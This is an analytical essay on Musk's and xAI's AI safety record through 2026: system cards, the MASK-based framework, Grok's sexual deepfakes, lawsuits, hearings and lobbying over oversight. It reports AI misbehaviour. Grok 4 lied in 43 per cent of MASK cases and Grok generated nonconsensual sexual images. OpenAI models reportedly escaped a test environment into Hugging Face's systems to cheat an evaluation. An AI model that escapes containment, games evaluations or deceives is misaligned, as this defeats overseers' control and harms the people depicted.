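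xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks late. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards, so the lateness was not unique. But the contents show why it mattered. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored about 60 per cent, while human experts score about 22. xAI reported that it had added filters to block questions about biological and chemical weapons. For six weeks the public had no way to know either fact. The company did publish cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, so on this point the criticism had some effect, or at least preceded an improvement.

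### The safety framework and the grades

xAI had published a draft safety framework in February 2025, to meet a deadline that the companies had accepted in Seoul. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the company had missed its own deadline. The final version appeared on 20 August, with the Grok 4 card.

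The final framework covers two dangers. One is malicious use, chiefly help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and xAI's limit is that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty of the requests it is supposed to refuse. The other is loss of control, the danger Musk has talked about since 2014. Here, xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that Hendrycks helped to create. Researchers find out what a model treats as true, then pressure it to say something else and count how often it lies.

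Grok 4 gave dishonest answers in 43 per cent of cases. Grok 4.1, in its reasoning mode, did so in 49 per cent and still passed.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, called the framework "dreadful". He argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with whether an AI might cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals. A model that lies when a user pushes it may just be doing what the user wants, and a model trying to escape human control would have good reason to appear honest during a test. He also didn't believe xAI's claim, made without evidence, that its security could stop a determined criminal group from stealing its models. A numerical limit lets outsiders see whether the company has kept to it, but this one was so loose that xAI could comply without making its models any safer.

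The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts, including Stuart Russell, grades each company in six areas such as risk assessment, current harms and planning for existential risk. The overall grades in its first three editions were:

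| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

xAI's grade improved once and then stopped, and its underlying score fell slightly between the second and third editions, even though it had published a framework and several cards in between. The grades are judgements, and a panel that values published documents will favour companies that write a lot of them. It is hard to blame hostility to Musk, though, since his foundation had been one of the institute's largest donors. The more useful comparison for Musk's defenders is in the area of existential risk, where no company scored above D in either 2025 edition. xAI was behind its main rivals, but the panel didn't think any of them had a credible plan for controlling the systems they were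 trying to build.

### The sexual deepfakes

In December 2025 xAI let all X users make and edit images with Grok. People quickly found they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly.

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company X had unsuccessfully sued in 2023. From a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million Grok images, its researchers estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The estimate for children implies only about a hundred such images in the sample, and it depends on judging ages by eye. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than nude, illegal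 or nonconsensual. Even if the true number were considerably lower, it would still be alarming.

Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero", and that the company would fix any bug that let users get around its rules. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general opened an investigation that month.

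The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, alleging that the company left out protections that were standard elsewhere, such as thorough testing before release, filters on requests and outputs, and outside evaluation. Virginia also alleges that Musk himself led a decision to use sexual content to win users for a "lagging product", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Oregon also cites an increase in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national clearing house, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that gets better at detecting abuse also files more reports.

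New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint against Musk personally and his companies. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the state's claim that Grok provided abuse images "depicting real children living in the State". The state also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company. If true, this would be the most damaging allegation for Musk, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings. A warning before the December release would suggest the company knowingly took the risk, while one in January might only show that it was slow to respond. No court has ruled on the three states' claims.

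The company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly and now screens every request before making an image and checks every image afterwards. This may well describe the later system, but it is a poor explanation of the first weeks, when, by the campaign group's estimate, Grok was making 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, many users probably didn't have to work hard to get around the safeguards.

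### The engineer's suit and the New York hearings

Accounts from inside xAI differ on how responsible Musk was for this. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the preceding weeks, and that Musk had complained that Grok was over-censored. In February, former employees told The Verge anonymously that safety was "a dead org" at xAI and that Musk considered it a form of censorship.

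Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position, blames the co-founder Jimmy Ba rather than Musk. He sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, alleging that Ba, his supervisor, fired him in September 2025 just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. The claim helps Musk somewhat because it comes from a man who is suing his company, but it also helps Kim's case to say that he was following the owner's wishes when Ba dismissed him. The companies did not immediately comment. Shortly before the suit, the Center for AI Safety, whose director had defended xAI's testing in 2025, named Kim its president.

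In September 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City Council, asked five AI companies to testify about safety under oath. Only Meta agreed at first. Stan's *'These firms owe it to the public'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed after she threatened to subpoena them, but xAI never answered. Menin subpoenaed xAI on 28 September, and it failed to appear on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) reports that it agreed to testify only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

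At the hearing on 16 October, Kim testified that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. He said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had replied that safety work was useless because AI "will kill us all anyway" (Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*). Kim is suing xAI, and these are his own recollections, though he gave them under oath.

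xAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, who testified that she knew nothing about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters she believed this was a lie. It is certainly odd that a government affairs manager hadn't heard of a lawsuit that Reuters had covered four months earlier, but that is a long way from proof of perjury. She may simply have been the wrong person to send, which would itself suggest how seriously xAI took the hearing.

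BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Menin also used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself in seconds. Castillo Madrid said the safety team could look into it. Menin's test was more informative than most of the testimony because it took place nine months after X had announced its restrictions and didn't depend on anyone's memory. The other companies did not impress the council much either. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that none of the four companies at the first hearing could put a number on the worst-case risk from their technology.

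### The turbines in Memphis

The AI ethics scholars had argued in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI companies already harm, and xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis is a good example of such harm. The company built it faster than the local grid could supply it, so it brought in gas turbines for power without air permits. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, counted 35 turbines at the site and used thermal images to show that most were running. The nearest neighbourhoods are largely Black and already had polluted air. The law centre estimated that the turbines could make xAI the city's largest industrial source of smog-forming nitrogen oxides.

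xAI said it was complying with the law, and local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they didn't measure ozone, which is the main worry with nitrogen oxides. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency clarified that turbines of this kind do need permits, which undercut the legal argument xAI had relied on.

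xAI saved months by starting its turbines before it had permission, and Memphis residents bore the risk. Residents can object to this without believing in superintelligence, but it is also a small example of what AI safety researchers expect to happen in an AI race.

### Product safety or existential risk

None of these failures involved an AI escaping human control. The MechaHitler posts came from a bad prompt and users who exploited it, and the deepfakes came from a tool that did what people asked. A defender of Musk can reasonably say that he warned about machines that might overpower humanity, not about offensive chatbots, and that a company can be careless about what its chatbot says and still be careful about the danger he described.

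Barak answered this in July 2025 by arguing that everyday safety and catastrophic safety often exercise "the same muscles", because both require a company to test its models, publish the results, find remedies and monitor what happens after release. In his view, a company that doesn't practise while the stakes are low won't be ready when they are high. 80,000 Hours similarly treats MechaHitler as a warning about AI agents that act on their own. An accidental change that goes unnoticed for sixteen hours is embarrassing in a chatbot but could be much worse in a system that controls money or computers.

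The argument is persuasive about xAI as an organisation, but less so about any particular model. A company might neglect pornography filters because its owner dislikes censorship and still guard its most dangerous systems closely. But xAI's record on the more serious risks isn't reassuring either. It released Grok 4 without showing whether the model could help make a biological weapon, and a model can lie almost half the time and still pass its test for loss of control. If Kim is right about the staffing, xAI also had very few people working on the problem.

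Musk's usual defence, that stopping alone would achieve nothing, does not excuse much of this record. Publishing a system card on time, checking who had changed a prompt or sending an informed witness to a hearing would hardly have slowed xAI down, and the companies it was racing against did at least some of these things while staying ahead of it.

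## The OpenAI trial, the slowdown calls and the lobbying reports, 2026

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and held what Fortune called a $75 billion IPO in June. Between those events, Musk asked a jury to find that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission by pursuing profit.

### The trial

Musk testified in Oakland, California, from 28 to 30 April. He told the jury that he had "extreme concerns" about AI, that it would be smarter than any human as soon as next year, and that it "could kill us all". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had tried to keep the subject out of her courtroom. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, she told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". With the jury out of the room, she also pointed out that Musk himself "is creating a company that is in the exact same space".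 Her remark that "this entire trial is a giant irony" came on the last day of testimony, while the lawyers were arguing about whose statements were accurate, although some accounts have her calling Musk's creation of the company ironic.

Her remark about xAI was an aside, and Musk could have answered it as he did in 2023, by saying that a spectator can't do much about how AI turns out. The testimony of his own expert witness, Stuart Russell, was more awkward for him. Russell said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity, and xAI was one of the companies in that struggle. Russell had signed the pause letter, and Musk's lawyers had hired him at $5,000 an hour.

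On 30 April Musk was asked whether xAI had trained Grok by distilling OpenAI's models, which means training one model on the answers of another. He called distillation a general practice among AI companies and, when pressed on whether that meant yes, answered "Partly". His answer is relevant to the charge that he sped up the AI race, because distillation lets a company that is behind catch up cheaply, which gives the leaders less time before somebody matches them. If most companies do it, though, xAI added only a little to that pressure.

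In court, Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own company. Musk's requests give this some support. He wanted Altman off OpenAI's board, and a win could have derailed OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public just as SpaceX was preparing to sell its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments in OpenAI broke any commitment. However, Musk had asked in April that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, so he did not stand to collect money himself. Either a competitor or a former donor who sincerely thought Altman was unfit to run OpenAI might have made these requests.

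The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, so it didn't need to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether he was sincere. He first sued seven months after announcing xAI, and critics can fairly ask why he waited until he had a competing company. But OpenAI had also become rich by then, and people tend to sue when the other side becomes rich.

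### "Join the club"

In July Musk gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. He guessed that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten. According to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had come out of OpenAI, and that the knock-on effects had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that every course of action led to acceleration, so he could either "be sad about it or join the club".

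Musk thus concedes the weaker form of the acceleration charge, that OpenAI sped up a race it did not start. This fits the view that he made a mistake in 2015 and wasn't being a hypocrite, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion he draws. If founding OpenAI sped up AI, then individual founders can affect its pace, and founding xAI probably sped it up too. He would have to argue that the field was so crowded by 2023 that one more competitor hardly mattered. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how much difference xAI makes, which he doesn't address by saying that "all roads lead to acceleration."

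Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He said the risk was "not zero", without repeating or withdrawing the figure. When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. She asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of killing him. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he answered. Musk is one of the people building AI, however, so he can do something about the risk.

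His remark about a stop button was the real change. In 2023 he had said that he would pause advanced AI if he could. Now he said he sometimes doubted whether anyone should press a stop button even if one existed, since he expected AI to bring abundance for everyone. Someone who expects an 80 or 90 per cent chance of paradise could reasonably refuse to give it up for good, and could still want to slow down, because a pause only delays the abundance. But the remark makes his warnings sound much less urgent, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

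### Whether taking part reduces the risk

Even if nobody can stop AI, that alone doesn't justify Musk taking part, because a new competitor can make AI more or less dangerous. He also needs to show that joining makes it less dangerous, and an example with invented numbers illustrates how hard that is.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if Musk stays out of the AI race. If he enters, he has a 20 per cent chance of leading, in which case his caution would lower the risk to 10 per cent. In the other 80 per cent of cases, somebody else leads a more crowded race, and the risk may rise to r per cent. The total risk if he enters is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × r, which equals 15 when r is 16.25. His entry therefore helps only if the added competition raises the risk under other leaders by less than 1.25 percentage points.

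The margin is so thin because Musk will probably lose. With a 10 per cent chance of leading, r can't exceed about 15.6, while with an even chance it could reach 20. The case for entry also depends on xAI being safer than its competitors. If the risk under Musk were also 15 per cent, any harm from the extra competition would make entry a mistake. xAI's record in 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to assume that he would be more careful than they are.

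Nobody knows the true values, so the example can't prove that Musk made things worse. He could also reply that it leaves out influence, since a company that never leads might still get the others to behave better, which would push r below 15. That is the best version of his argument, and whether it holds depends on how much competition he adds and how he uses his influence.

### SpaceX's spending and its sales to Anthropic

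Musk is adding a lot of competition to the AI race. On SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August, he said the company believed it was building computing capacity faster than anyone else. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports a tentative target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. SpaceX spent $15.83 billion on AI computing in one quarter, which was 86 per cent of its capital spending and about six times what its AI business took in.

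Musk has not necessarily increased the world's AI computing by that much, because chips are scarce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month that his company could meet only about 70 per cent of demand, so most of the chips SpaceX buys would otherwise go to someone else, perhaps OpenAI or Google. SpaceX's contribution is speed, since chips can't be used until someone has a building and enough electricity for them. Colossus showed how quickly Musk's people can provide both.

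SpaceX sells some of this computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. In September 2025 Musk said that winning was never a possible outcome for Anthropic. By July 2026 he had admitted that he was "clearly wrong" and that Anthropic was the leader in AI. In the same post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026), he promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly".

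Musk's rental of data centres to Anthropic counts against the simplest claim that rivalry drives his warnings, since a man bent on crippling his competitors would not rent data centres to the strongest of them. It also supports the charge that he is accelerating AI, because his construction now speeds up the leading laboratory as well as his own. The rental complicates his claim that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. He can't, but two weeks before the Economist interview he was writing as if he could badly hurt Anthropic, which he considered the front-runner. Cutting Anthropic off would probably just have handed the lead to another company, and people would have called it sabotage. He could have avoided both problems by making the rental conditional on safety commitments, though a customer with other offers might have refused.

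### Competitors as inspectors

Musk did have a plan for using his influence, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would give its competitors a week or two of early access so they could look for dangers. The government would act only if someone flagged a problem and the developer wasn't dealing with it. Musk thought officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release. He wanted the system to start "immediately" and to include Chinese laboratories, with warnings going to both Washington and Beijing.

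The idea has advantages. Competitors have the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them, and including China answers the usual objection that caution only helps the other side. It would also bind xAI at least as much as anyone else.

The same motives could undermine Musk's review. A competitor gains by exaggerating a fault, and companies that expect to review each other again may learn to be lenient. Early access might also help a laboratory copy the model it was supposed to inspect, a natural concern about a company that had partly trained on OpenAI's models. A review a week or two before release may also come too late. The day after the interview was recorded, OpenAI began disclosing that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models did this to cheat on an internal evaluation,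 a stage that Musk's review might not have covered.

Musk could have started on a smaller scale without waiting for anyone. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though they did not share unreleased models. xAI was not a member.

The plan is also much weaker than what Musk used to ask for, because it would make the government a last resort. In 2017 he wanted a regulator that could make every company pause, and in 2024 he supported a California bill that would have let the state sue.

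### The order Trump shelved in May

When Musk proposed this, he had already been accused of helping to stop a milder form of government review. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that early in May xAI had joined Google and Microsoft in agreeing to give the Commerce Department early access to its models. The White House then responded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking, by drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the order, but President Trump put off signing it on 21 May, when technology executives were already on their way to the ceremony.

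Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes Trump's reversal to a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and to similar calls from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Unnamed people gave Semafor a similar account. Sacks feared that a later government would make the voluntary tests compulsory.

Musk denied the accusation. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign (Gulf News, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call. Both denials are specific about timing, and the accusation rests on anonymous sources, so this episode is poor evidence against Musk. It also changed little, since Trump released a closely similar order on 2 June, less than two weeks after shelving the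 first (Hendrix, 2026, *A Big AI Week in Washington*).

### The slowdown call and the calls to Trump

The September reports are harder to explain away because they concern a plan that Musk had praised. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. The industry would fund it, on the model of FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) listed Musk among those who publicly approved, and he built on the idea in the Economist interview.

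Musk's enthusiasm seems to have faded by early September. Sacks said Musk favoured a voluntary body like the one that rates films (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Around the same time, when a White House official asked him at a G20 innovation summit what governments should do about new technology, Musk recommended an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which new things are legal by default (Axios' *AI+ Government*).

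Then an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Musk first called this part of a "psy op" and said it seemed "like a setup". But he soon took credit for having long warned about AI, and more or less agreed that it had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on 11 or 12 September (accounts differ). He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Altman agreed the same day, and Musk also backed the call. On the 13th Trump dismissed it, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On the 14th Musk told a podcast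 that the danger was "very significant at this point" and that people should believe the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who were warning about it. The next day, Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet.

On 17 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang had each urged Trump not to set up the kind of body Hassabis had proposed, and that the plan had then made no progress. They argued that it would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google too much influence. They also objected to how it would be composed and run, according to a Korean summary by 정 (2026), *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*.

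It isn't clear whether Musk spoke to Trump before or after endorsing the slowdown. The Korean summary puts the conversations "in recent weeks", while Duprey puts them in the week before the story, which would be almost exactly when Musk made the endorsement. If he spoke to Trump first, he may have changed his mind, as he did about Coxon. If he spoke to Trump afterwards, he was publicly asking for caution while privately helping to kill a means of enforcing it.

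Musk's objection has some merit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's call, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. If three leading companies write the tests, they could write them to suit themselves, and a person can want AI to slow down without wanting his competitors to control the slowdown. This may explain why he liked the plan in July but not in September. Others also doubted official oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. That gives Musk's objection little support, because Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body, not a White House agency.

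If Musk was worried about who would run the body, he could have asked for seats on it or for a neutral body with the same powers. The alternative Sacks attributed to him was voluntary, like film ratings, which don't keep a film from being released. Musk's reported objection in 2026, that the rules would help his competitors and constrain him, is better evidence for the rivalry charge than the 2023 pause letter, because critics had to guess why he signed the letter. Still, he may not have changed the outcome. Trump already thought that slowing down would help China, Sacks was pressing the same view, and Huang and Zuckerberg were calling too.

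Judd Legum, a journalist who writes a newsletter about the very rich, took the episode as a sign that the whole slowdown call might be insincere. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) he contrasted Musk's "psy op" remark with his later endorsement, and argued that Amodei's remedies were "relatively toothless" and that nothing showed Anthropic reining in its own models. He also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting the government to ban cheap, openly available competitors in the name of safety. Whether or not McNamee's theory is right about those companies, it fits Musk badly. In July Musk had opposed efforts to stop American companies from using Chinese models, and he told The Economist that Chinese firms had a "good chance" of leading at some point. Legum's criticism of the companies' conduct is stronger, because a company can endorse a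 slower pace without slowing down, and Musk's target of 20 gigawatts implied expansion.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, which CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes as a response to mounting calls for tighter guardrails. Zuckerberg had helped shape the accord, according to Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026) counted six signatories from the industry and objected that three of them had helped design the rules meant to police them. The article is tagged with Musk's name, but that doesn't establish that he signed. Even if he did, his signature would reveal little, since a company faces no penalty for breaking a "morally binding" promise.
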